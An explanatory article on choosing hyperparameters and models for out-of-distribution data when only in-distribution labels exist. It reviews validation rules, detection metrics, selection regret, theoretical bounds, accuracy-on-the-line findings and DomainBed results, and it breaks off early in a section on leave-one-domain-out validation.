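# Choosing hyperparameters and models without out-of-distribution labels: what in-distribution validation can and cannot do

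## What is being chosen, and with what data?

Model selection in machine learning means choosing one of several trained models. This is routine when the model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. The practitioner sets aside some labelled examples, tests every model on them and keeps the most accurate. Selection is harder when the model will be used on a different kind of data, such as scans from a new hospital or photographs taken in different weather, and nobody has labelled those data. Researchers call data from the same source as the labelled training set in-distribution (ID) and data from any other source out-of-distribution (OOD). The problem is to choose a model for OOD data when only ID data are labelled.

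### Candidates, and why validation normally works

A training algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters, a large set of numbers, to fit labelled examples. Hyperparameters are quantities set before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the weight decay (how strongly training pulls them towards zero) and the number of updates. Methods that aim to cope with shifted data usually add more, such as the weight on a penalty for treating different hospitals differently. Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the network from various moments in the run, any of which could be used. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) counts choosing hyperparameters, checkpoints and architecture variants as model selection. A candidate is one trained model produced by one combination of such settings. A selection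 rule scores the candidates and returns one of them.

The standard rule is to validate candidates on held-out ID data. Let R be a candidate's error rate over the whole ID distribution, and suppose we measure its error on n labelled examples drawn independently from that distribution and not used in training. The expected value of the measured error is R, so the measured error is an unbiased estimate of R.

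The estimate is also precise. According to lecture notes from UMass, the measured error lies within √(log(2/δ)/n) of R with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, that is 1.9 percentage points. Covering 64 candidates at once means dividing δ by 64, which widens the margin only to 2.8 points. The candidate with the lowest measured error can then be at most 5.6 points worse than the best one (2.8 if its own error was measured too low, plus 2.8 if the best one's was measured too high), and it is usually much closer. The selected candidate's measured error is slightly too low on average, because chance helped it get selected. Practitioners therefore keep a third set of examples, the test set, for a final measurement.

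All of this depends on the validation examples coming from the distribution the model will face. When they don't, validation on training data gives a biased estimate of accuracy and often leads to poor hyperparameters, as *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) points out. Collecting more ID examples doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of ID accuracy more precise.

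*A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) gives an example from eICU, a collection of intensive-care records. As weight decay increased, ID performance got worse, while OOD performance improved at first and then declined. With longer training, two of the model types kept improving on ID data, but their OOD performance rose and then fell. Someone choosing by ID performance would have used too little weight decay and trained those two model types for too long.

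### A car in the sun, a car in the snow, a deer

"Out-of-distribution" covers two quite different situations. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, illustrate them with a driving system that learned from pictures taken in sunny weather. A car on a sunny day is ID. A car in the snow is a case of covariate shift: the input looks different, but it still belongs to a known class, and the system should classify it as a car. A deer, if the training data contained no deer, is a case of semantic shift. None of the system's classes is correct for it, so the system should reject it. (A deer in the snow also counts as semantic shift, since the class is what decides.)

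The two situations call for two components. A classifier assigns inputs to known classes, and a detector decides which inputs to reject before anyone trusts the classifier's answer. The two can conflict. A snowy car and a deer both look unlike the training pictures, so a detector that rejects everything unfamiliar will wrongly reject the car too.

Covariate shift alone can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembles ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. One task is to recognise tumours in tissue slides. A standard model reached 93.2% accuracy on new slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 70.3% on slides from another hospital.

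A deployed system meets all three kinds of input in some proportion. Bai and colleagues write the resulting stream of unlabelled data, known as wild data, as a mixture:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

P_in, P_covariate and P_semantic are the distributions of ID, covariate-shifted and semantically shifted inputs. The shares of covariate-shifted and semantically shifted inputs are π_c and π_s. In their main experiments Bai and colleagues set π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1, so a thousand wild pictures would contain about 400 sunny cars, 500 snowy cars and 100 deer. In deployment nobody knows these shares, and the pictures aren't labeled by group. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lets both the shares and the shifted distributions change over time, as they would with the seasons.

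### Four measures

ID accuracy and OOD accuracy measure how often the classifier is right. If it gets 940 of 1,000 sunny pictures right, its ID accuracy is 94%. If it gets 700 of 1,000 snowy pictures right, its OOD accuracy is 70%. Pictures of deer don't count toward either figure, because none of the answers the classifier can give is right for them.

The detector needs its own measures. It scores how unusual each picture looks and rejects pictures that score above a threshold. One measure is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. "Positive" here means ID, the reverse of what many readers would expect, so a false positive is an unknown input that the detector accepts. The evaluator sets the threshold so that 95% of ID pictures pass, then measures the share of unknown inputs that also pass, which should be low. If the unknown inputs are 200 deer and 40 pass, FPR95 is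 20%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a random unknown input gets a higher unusualness score than a random ID input. Suppose three sunny pictures score 1, 2 and 4, and two deer score 3 and 5. The deer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a deer and a sunny picture, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

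The two detector measures can rank detectors differently. Bai and colleagues tested detectors on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with pictures of house numbers as the unknown inputs. A detector that uses the classifier's highest class probability had an FPR95 of 48.49% and an AUROC of 91.89%. One that combines all of the classifier's raw outputs into an "energy" score had an FPR95 of 35.59% and an AUROC of 90.96%. The energy score is better on FPR95, where lower is better, but worse on AUROC, so one has to choose a measure before choosing the best detector.

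Setting the 95% threshold requires only ID data, but measuring how many unknown inputs pass it requires examples already identified as unknown, which practitioners usually lack.

### Who has which data

The available data determine which selection rules a practitioner can use at all.

| Data at hand | In the driving example | Selection rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ID labels only | Labelled sunny pictures from one city | ID validation |
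| ID labels from several domains | Labelled sunny pictures from four cities | Training-domain validation; leave-one-domain-out validation |
| ID labels plus wild data | The same, plus unlabelled pictures from cars on the road | The rules above, plus validators: scores that need no target labels |
| Labelled OOD data | Snowy cars with the label "car", deer with the label "unknown" | Validation on a separate shifted set; oracle selection, if the labels come from the test distribution |

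A domain is one source of data, such as a city or a hospital. Training-domain validation pools held-out examples from every training domain and keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy on the pool. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this assumes the training and test distributions are similar. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model on all but one of the training domains, scores it on the domain left out, repeats this for each domain, and averages the scores. It assumes that the training domains and the future domain come from a common population of domains.

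Wild data make further rules possible, each with its own assumptions. Some validators measure how confident a candidate's predictions are on the unlabelled inputs. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) observes that these validators assume confidence goes together with accuracy. Others use the labelled ID examples but give more weight to those that resemble the wild data. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for physical simulations, uses this kind of reweighting. Reweighting is sound only if the relation between input and label is the same in the ID and wild data.

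Labelled OOD data used for tuning needn't come from the test distribution. Koh and colleagues tune on a separate shifted validation set. In their wildlife dataset, for example, the training, validation and test photographs come from three distinct sets of cameras.

Oracle selection goes further and chooses with labels from the test distribution itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it in DomainBed, their testbed for comparing methods, but they do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They also limit each algorithm to 20 evaluations on the test domain, since with unlimited access one could simply train on that domain. Oracle selection is useful as a yardstick because it measures how much better selection could do. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) makes this point about a different choice, which views of an image a model should use. Without an oracle, one could not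 calculate that a score captured only 4.5% of the available gain.

Most practitioners don't have the data that the bottom row of the table requires. Often the data don't exist yet. Koh and colleagues give the examples of a shopping site where new users keep signing up and ecologists who keep putting up new cameras. Data that do exist may be expensive, like patient records from many hospitals or household surveys in new countries. Privacy can also restrict access, and Koh and colleagues give it as one reason why education has so few standard datasets.

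Semantic shift poses an extra problem because there is no useful limit to what can fall outside the known classes. *LoD* (2025) calls the space of potential OOD data prohibitively large. Researchers can collect stand-in unknowns, but according to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), these may not match the unknowns that appear in deployment, and someone has to remove any images that belong to known classes.

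### Selection regret

Selection regret measures what a rule's choice costs. It is the OOD performance of the best candidate minus that of the candidate the rule chose. (For FPR95, where lower is better, the subtraction runs the other way.) Take three invented candidates:

| Candidate | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 68% |
| B | 94.6% | 75% |
| C | 93.0% | 72% |

ID validation picks A. The best choice for snow was B, so the regret is 75 − 68 = 7 points. A rule that picked C would have a regret of 3 points. Picking at random gives an average regret of 3.3 points, so ID validation does worse than random choice in this example.

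In real experiments, regret can be much smaller. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, trained 64 settings on each of eight image-classification tasks and measured all of them on the target domain. Training-domain validation had an average regret of 0.943 points. The choice of setting mattered, since the best setting beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the task. The 0.943 figure is probably slightly too high, because the top score among 64 noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

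Validation can miss the best candidate and still choose one that performs nearly as well. In five of the six hyperparameter searches in *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one shifted test set. In the search on polyp images, however, the two misses were by only 0.005 and 0.009 on an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1, less than the study treats as a real difference. The validation choice also had the highest average score over the three shifted polyp sets.

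Regret also doesn't reflect how hard the shifted data are. If snow lowered every candidate's score by 20 points, their order would stay the same and ID validation would have zero regret. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) measured the rank correlation between candidates' losses in validation and in deployment (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). It was 0.72 on one deliberately mismatched molecular task, but 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks, where validation gave almost no information about which model to deploy.

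### Why tuning on the test distribution spoils the forecast

Suppose a researcher has labelled snowy pictures, uses them to choose among A, B and C, and publishes B's 75%. A practitioner with only sunny labels uses the same method, validates on those labels and chooses A, which scores 68% on snowy pictures. The published 75% is correct for B, but it overstates what the practitioner gets from the method by 7 points, the full selection regret, because the researcher chose B using snowy labels that the practitioner doesn't have.

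Choosing and reporting on the same examples is a second, more familiar source of inflation. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured this effect without any shift by tuning models once on a validation set and once on the test set. With 30 random settings per search, tuning on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 1 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. The ranking of architectures was unchanged on CIFAR-10, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on MRPC.

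This is reassuring about ordinary benchmarks, but it doesn't carry over to shifted data. Fregonara and colleagues drew validation and test examples from one pool, and in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs both ways of tuning chose the same setting. Under a shift, different settings can perform best on the two sets, and the gap then includes the regret as well as the luck.

Test labels can also leak into the design of a selection rule, even one that uses no target labels when it runs. This happens if its inventor tries several rules on a benchmark and keeps the one that does best there. Zaveri guarded against this by developing a rule on two benchmarks and freezing it before testing it on two others.

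## When does in-distribution accuracy rank models correctly on shifted data?

Validation on clean ID data gives a precise estimate of each candidate's ID accuracy. This helps with choosing a model for shifted data only if the candidates rank in roughly the same order there. The order can change when a shift hurts some candidates much more than others. Choosing by ID accuracy therefore assumes that candidates with higher ID accuracy also do better, or at most slightly worse, on the shifted data.

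### What theory guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known bound on the error a classifier can make after a shift. They call the distribution that supplies the labels the source (here, ID) and the one where the classifier will work the target (here, OOD). Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration, each of which sorts inputs into two classes. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every classifier h in H satisfies

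ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the target error. The first term on the right is the source error, which ID validation estimates.

The second term, ½ d, is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. If some pair disagrees on 3% of sunny pictures and 15% of snowy ones, ½ d is at least 0.12. Counting disagreements doesn't require labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate this term. In practice, one estimates it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the estimate.

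The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If the classifier with the lowest sum mislabels 2% of sunny pictures and 4% of snowy pictures, λ is 0.06. Calculating λ requires target labels.

The proof compares h with the best compromise, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on source inputs. On source inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

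For a fixed H, the divergence and λ are the same for every candidate, so the bound ranks candidates by source error. This doesn't show that ID validation picks the best model for the target, because an upper bound only limits how high each candidate's target error can be. Suppose ½ d + λ is 0.10, and candidates A and B have source errors of 5% and 6%. Their target errors can't exceed 15% and 16%, but they could be 14% and 7%. ID validation would then choose A, even though B has half the target error.

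The same proof in the other direction shows that target error also can't be more than ½ d + λ below source error, so each candidate's target error is within 10 points of its source error. The bound guarantees which of two candidates has the lower target error only if their source errors differ by more than 20 points, which is rare among serious candidates.

### When candidates learn different representations

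A neural network turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers, which it then classifies. One can apply the bound to these representations instead of the raw inputs. The divergence and λ then differ between candidates, because each candidate has learned its own representation. Many methods for shifted data train the network to make source and target representations similar, which lowers the divergence. This training may also raise λ, and detecting that requires target labels.

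*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they are above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 3/2. Each classifier in H assigns class 1 to the inputs inside some interval.

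Candidate A assigns class 1 to raw inputs between −½ and 3/2, which is correct for every input in both distributions. Candidate B first adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones, after which the source and target inputs are both spread evenly from 0 to 1. But class 1 is the upper half of that range for source inputs and the lower half for target inputs, so B's error rate on the target equals its accuracy on the source.

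| Candidate | Source error | ½ d | λ | Bound | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (raw number) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B (aligned representation) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In-distribution validation can't distinguish between these candidates, and the full bound is the same for both. A rule that added the estimated divergence to the source error would choose B, which is wrong on every target input.

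### Accuracy on the line

Theory does not guarantee that models keep their ranking under shift, so the case for ID validation is mostly empirical. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted ID accuracy against OOD accuracy. For many shifts, the points fell close to a rising straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs, the linear fit had an R² of 0.997. For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984.

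Their experiment most relevant to hyperparameter selection varied model size, regularisation, optimiser and training length on CIFAR-10. These changes moved models along the line but hardly ever off it (R² = 0.99). In such a setting, the candidate with the best ID accuracy is also the best or close to the best on the shifted data.

These plots use probit axes. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3. This spreads out accuracies near 100%. Suppose OOD probits are 0.7 times ID probits. Models with ID accuracies of 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.9% then have OOD accuracies of 75.8%, 91.9% and 98.2%. The last step adds about 2 points on ID data and 6 on OOD data, so the line through these models is straight on the probit plot but would bend on an ordinary one. The probit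 scale keeps the models in the same order, so it doesn't change which one ID validation picks.

Miller and colleagues also describe a simple case in which the line has to appear. Inputs of two classes form round clouds (Gaussian distributions) in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and it also moves the two centres a distance β in opposite directions along a randomly chosen line. For a linear classifier that doesn't depend on the random direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

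|probit(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) · probit(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 log(2/δ)/d)

The right side shrinks as d grows, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction the classifier uses. With d = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.009. This result depends on the direction of the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers learned. That condition fails if, for example, they learned to recognise cows partly by grass and the shift moves the cows to a beach.

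Exceptions were already known in 2021. On the WILDS tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. On CIFAR-10 images with independent noise added to every pixel, the R² between ID and OOD accuracy was only 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as the Gaussian model predicts.

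Some shifts produced more than one line relating ID to OOD accuracy. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Weight decay also seemed to affect the relation among the pretrained models. If weight decay moves a candidate to a different line, higher ID accuracy no longer implies higher OOD accuracy, even when each line fits perfectly.

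### Close candidates

An R² of 0.99 across a thousand assorted models is weak evidence that ID accuracy will correctly rank the twenty candidates in one hyperparameter search. Suppose ID accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across a large collection, and OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy minus 15, plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point. Then R² is 100/(100 + 1), or 0.99. If we compare only candidates from this collection whose ID accuracies have a standard deviation of half a point, the scatter stays the same but R² falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.20. When two of these candidates differ by half a point in ID accuracy, the one with lower ID accuracy has higher OOD accuracy about 36% of the time.

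With a scatter of 1 point, though, choosing the wrong one of two close candidates usually loses only a point or two of accuracy. This is consistent with Zaveri's hyperparameter searches, where selecting by ID validation lost less than a point on average. The useful measure is therefore the scatter around the line, in accuracy points, among candidates like one's own, and on the tissue slides that scatter was tens of points.

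Validation scores can't be used to rank models once they all reach the maximum. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes a fake-news classifier trained with five different random seeds and tested on articles about new topics. Its validation F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged 0.9999 with a standard deviation of 0.0001. On the new topics, F1 averaged 0.26. This was partly due to the decision threshold, since setting it with test labels would have raised F1 to 0.80. But the classifier also ranked articles less accurately than a simple linear model did. Its best run had an average precision (a measure of ranking quality) of 0.923, compared with 0.948 for the linear model.

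Pooling different models can also hide a pattern that is visible within each model's results. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks for the tissue-slide task that differed only in their original random seed, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. At ten passes, the networks had similar ID accuracies but very different OOD accuracies, so plotting them together produced a vertical line. When each network was plotted separately across all training lengths, most plots showed lower OOD accuracy at higher ID accuracy. The separate plots are the relevant ones for deciding when to stop training, because that decision compares versions of the same network.

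### Noisy labels and hidden subsets

The linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy can break down or even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to a combination of wrong training labels, models that memorise them, and features that are irrelevant to the true label. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images, making the region of the world correlate with the label. With correct labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. When many labels were wrong and the models fitted all of them, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. With the same wrong labels but models that did not fit all of them, the relation was positive again, though weaker.

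A model can't fit a wrong label using the features that determine the right one, so it gives weight to irrelevant features instead. Each weight may be tiny and do little harm on ID data, but the effects add up when a shift moves many irrelevant features at once. Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 irrelevant features, and the shift moves each feature by 0.5 in the harmful direction. The classifier's score changes by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5, enough to reverse any correct decision made by a margin of less than 5.

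In the simulations of this linear case, larger training sets with noisy labels raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise. A practitioner can check for part of this risk without OOD data by seeing whether any candidates perfectly fit training labels that are known to contain errors. ID accuracy is a less trustworthy guide to those candidates.

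Across models, ID and OOD accuracy can also be positively correlated on a full OOD dataset but negatively correlated on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of those examples on which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was as low as possible. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For wildlife photographs at a new location, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, about 16% of the total.

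It may seem impossible for 77% of the X-rays to show a negative correlation while the whole set shows a strong positive one. Two invented models show how it happens:

| Model | ID accuracy | Accuracy on the 77% | Accuracy on the other 23% | Overall OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 40% | 63.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 90% | 66.9% |

Model 2 is better on in-distribution data and on the new X-rays overall. It is worse for most patients, but its large gain on the remaining images outweighs that loss.

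A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models that they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the reversed subsets weren't just hard images. The size of the effect varied a lot, and on PACS, which tests object recognition across artistic styles, the reversed subset was less than a tenth of the data. These results don't make ID validation a bad way to choose a model for the full mixture of X-rays, but it is a bad way if the deployed system mostly sees patients like those in the subset, or if its owner cares about accuracy for each group of patients.

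The choice of benchmarks may also make the line look more common than it is. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading features, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line, so they conclude that these datasets mostly lack such shifts. If so, a practitioner who expects a misleading feature to change in deployment has little reason to rely on the benchmark results.

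### Two worlds with the same data

A selection rule that also uses unlabelled target data cannot do better without further assumptions. Suppose a hospital is choosing between models A and B using labelled scans from its old scanner and unlabelled scans from a new one. Out of 1,000 new scans, 200 contain a faint shadow that never appeared in the old ones. A classifies scans with the shadow as diseased and B ignores the shadow, so they disagree on exactly these 200 scans. They agree on the other 800 and get 720 of them right.

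If the shadows are early signs of disease, A is right on 920 scans and B on 720. If they are harmless artefacts of the new scanner, the figures are reversed. The labelled old scans and the unlabelled new scans are the same in both cases. Any rule that relies only on these data must therefore make the same choice in both, and in one of them its regret is 20 points.

Choosing at random doesn't solve this problem. Let q be the share of target inputs on which A and B disagree. Here, A is right on all of those inputs in the first world, and B is right on all of them in the second. A rule that picks A with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)q in the first world and pq in the second. The larger of the two is at least q/2, which is what a coin flip achieves. So without target labels or further assumptions, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than a coin flip. More unlabelled scans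 would only give a more precise estimate of how common the shadows are.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved a closely related result for classifiers that can return several labels when the right one is uncertain. They construct two target distributions with the same inputs and the same labelled source data, but a certain class occurs in a certain region of inputs under only one of them. Without target labels, a method that includes the right label often enough under both distributions must return unnecessarily large sets of labels under one of them. These classifiers can always include the right label by returning every label, but a selection rule has no such option because it must return one candidate.

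The two worlds are a worst case, and real shifts may be less severe. But *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for estimating accuracy without target labels fail when the groups in the data carry strong spurious correlations.

### Assumptions that rule out one of the worlds

Han and colleagues' result applies when the relation between inputs and labels may change in any way. They note that it does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a bounded density ratio, each of which excludes some of the possible changes.

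In strict covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. This condition isn't enough for the hospital to choose a model, because its old scans contain no shadows and so give no evidence of how shadows relate to the labels. The source must also contain every kind of input that occurs in the target. If it does, reweighting the source examples to match the target inputs gives a sound estimate of target accuracy.

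Suppose 2% of the old scans had contained shadows after all, compared with 20% of the new ones. Validation gives these accuracies:

| Candidate | With shadow | Without shadow | ID accuracy (2% shadows) | Reweighted accuracy (20% shadows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 96% | 95.3% | 88.8% |
| B | 90% | 95% | 94.9% | 94.0% |

Ordinary ID validation picks A, and reweighting correctly picks B. But the reweighted estimates depend heavily on a few examples. In a validation set of 10,000 old scans, only 200 have shadows, and those 200 receive a fifth of the total weight.

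Ben David, Lu and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that assuming covariate shift isn't enough to guarantee successful learning. The two distributions must also have similar inputs, and some classifier in the hypothesis class must do well on both. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly helps in one and does serious harm in the other.

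Under the label shift assumption, the mix of classes changes but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. We can then estimate the new mix from unlabelled target data, provided the classes look different enough. Suppose model A detects 70% of diseased patients and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones, while model B classifies 90% of each group correctly. With disease in 10% of the old scans, A's accuracy is 92.5% and B's is 90%. If A flags 31% of the new scans as diseased, the new share of diseased patients π satisfies 0.70π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.31, which gives π = 0.4. At that share, A's accuracy falls to 85% and B's stays at 90%, so B is the better choice.

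A bounded density ratio limits how much more common any combination of input and label can be in the target than in the source. If the limit is 2, a candidate's target error is at most twice its source error. This bound usually doesn't determine how candidates rank on the target. For example, candidates with source errors of 4% and 5% would have target errors of at most 8% and 10%, so either candidate could have the lower target error.

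Even when an assumption makes the answer knowable in principle, finding it may take a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also describe cases in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which is usually much cheaper than labelled data.

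The hospital can only partly test these assumptions with unlabelled data. It may find that the target contains inputs the source lacks, like the shadows, or that no mix of the old classes reproduces the new inputs, which is evidence against label shift. But it can't check whether the probability of each label for a given input is unchanged, as covariate shift assumes. For that, it would have to know something about the new scanner or get some of the new scans labelled.

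## How does in-distribution validation compare with other selection rules?

Unlabelled data isn't enough to tell which of these assumptions holds, but experiments can show how well selection rules work in practice. Benchmarks have labels for their shifted data, so researchers can apply each rule without those labels, then use them to measure how well the selected model performs.

### Three rules on seven datasets

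Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the best-known comparison of selection rules in July 2020. Their testbed, DomainBed, contained seven image datasets, each divided into several domains. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Each domain served in turn as the test domain, and the others supplied the training data.

They compared nine algorithms. One was ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the error over all training examples. The other eight are designed to prepare the network for new domains, for example by giving more weight to domains with larger errors or by making the network's features similar across domains.

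Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings for every algorithm and test domain. They set aside 20% of each domain for choosing among the resulting models. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and splits, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

Training-domain validation, leave-one-domain-out validation and oracle selection then each chose from the same 20 settings. Oracle selection could use only the final checkpoint of each run.

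These are the average OOD accuracies for ERM. The right-hand column is a recalculation that leaves out one dataset, Colored MNIST:

| Selection rule | All seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 70.7% |

The choice of selection rule changed ERM's average across all seven datasets by up to 5.1 points. The choice of algorithm mattered less, since no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than 0.9 points under the same rule.

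Most of the gap between the two practical rules comes from Colored MNIST, a synthetic set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in different domains. Without it, the lead of training-domain validation over leave-one-domain-out validation shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8, and about half of the remaining 0.8 comes from PACS. The other eight algorithms follow the same pattern, and training-domain validation still leads for each of them by 0.2 to 2.5 points on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST.

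The oracle's lead over training-domain validation falls from 1.9 points to 1.2. Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, accounts for 0.9 of those 1.2 points. On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the oracle did slightly worse than training-domain validation (67.1% against 67.5%). This can happen because the oracle rule used a sample of the test domain and did not allow early stopping.

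Leaving out Colored MNIST shows how much one dataset affects the averages, but doesn't invalidate the result on that dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain changes the relation between image and label. Readers who expect such a change in deployment should give it more weight than the other six, while those who expect only new cameras or styles should give it less.

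Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also warn that their result does not prove training-domain validation is the right way to tune. It beat the only other practical rule they tried, but the oracle results showed that selection could still be improved.

### Why a method needs a selection rule

Many earlier papers on new domains did not explain how hyperparameters were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for selecting hyperparameters is incomplete, because the selection is itself a learning problem and requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Methods for new domains differ in exactly this assumption.

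Their own results show how much this can matter. One of the nine algorithms, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. These are its averages over all seven datasets, next to ERM's:

| Rule for IRM | Rule for ERM | IRM | ERM | Apparent gain from IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Training-domain validation | 66.0% | 67.0% | −1.0 |
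| Oracle | Oracle | 69.2% | 68.9% | +0.3 |
| Oracle | Training-domain validation | 69.2% | 67.0% | +2.2 |

The comparison in the last row is unfair, but a reader couldn't tell that from a paper that didn't describe its tuning. Even the gain of 0.3 points depends on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM has the lowest average under oracle selection of the nine algorithms.

One could object that methods and selection rules are separate inventions, and that a method may be valuable before anyone knows how to tune it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz partly agree, accepting methods that lack a selection rule as stepping stones. They suggest evaluating these methods with oracle selection, provided that researchers label the results as oracle-selected, limit access to the test domain, and don't compare the results with baselines tuned without an oracle.

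Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a selection rule that follows from an explicit assumption. They assume that features which vary little between the training domains will also vary little in new domains. Their rule therefore scores a candidate by

validation accuracy − r × variation

where variation measures how much the distribution of the network's features, within each class, differs between training domains. The constant r sets how heavily variation counts.

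Suppose candidate A has an accuracy of 0.95 and a variation of 0.30, while B has 0.94 and 0.10. With r = 0.1, A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.93, so the rule picks B. With r = 0.01, A scores 0.947 and B scores 0.939, so it picks A. So r is itself a hyperparameter, and ID accuracy can't show which value is best for a new domain. The rule also misses any feature that is stable across the training domains but changes in the test domain. For example, if every training hospital uses the same brand of scanner, image features specific to that brand will look stable.

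### Validating on a whole domain

The poor results of leave-one-domain-out validation in DomainBed are surprising, because it seems to imitate the real task. A model for a new hospital has to work on a hospital it has never seen, and this rule tests exactly that. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that the rule is in fact the better one. ("DG" stands for domain generalisation, the study of models for unseen domains.)

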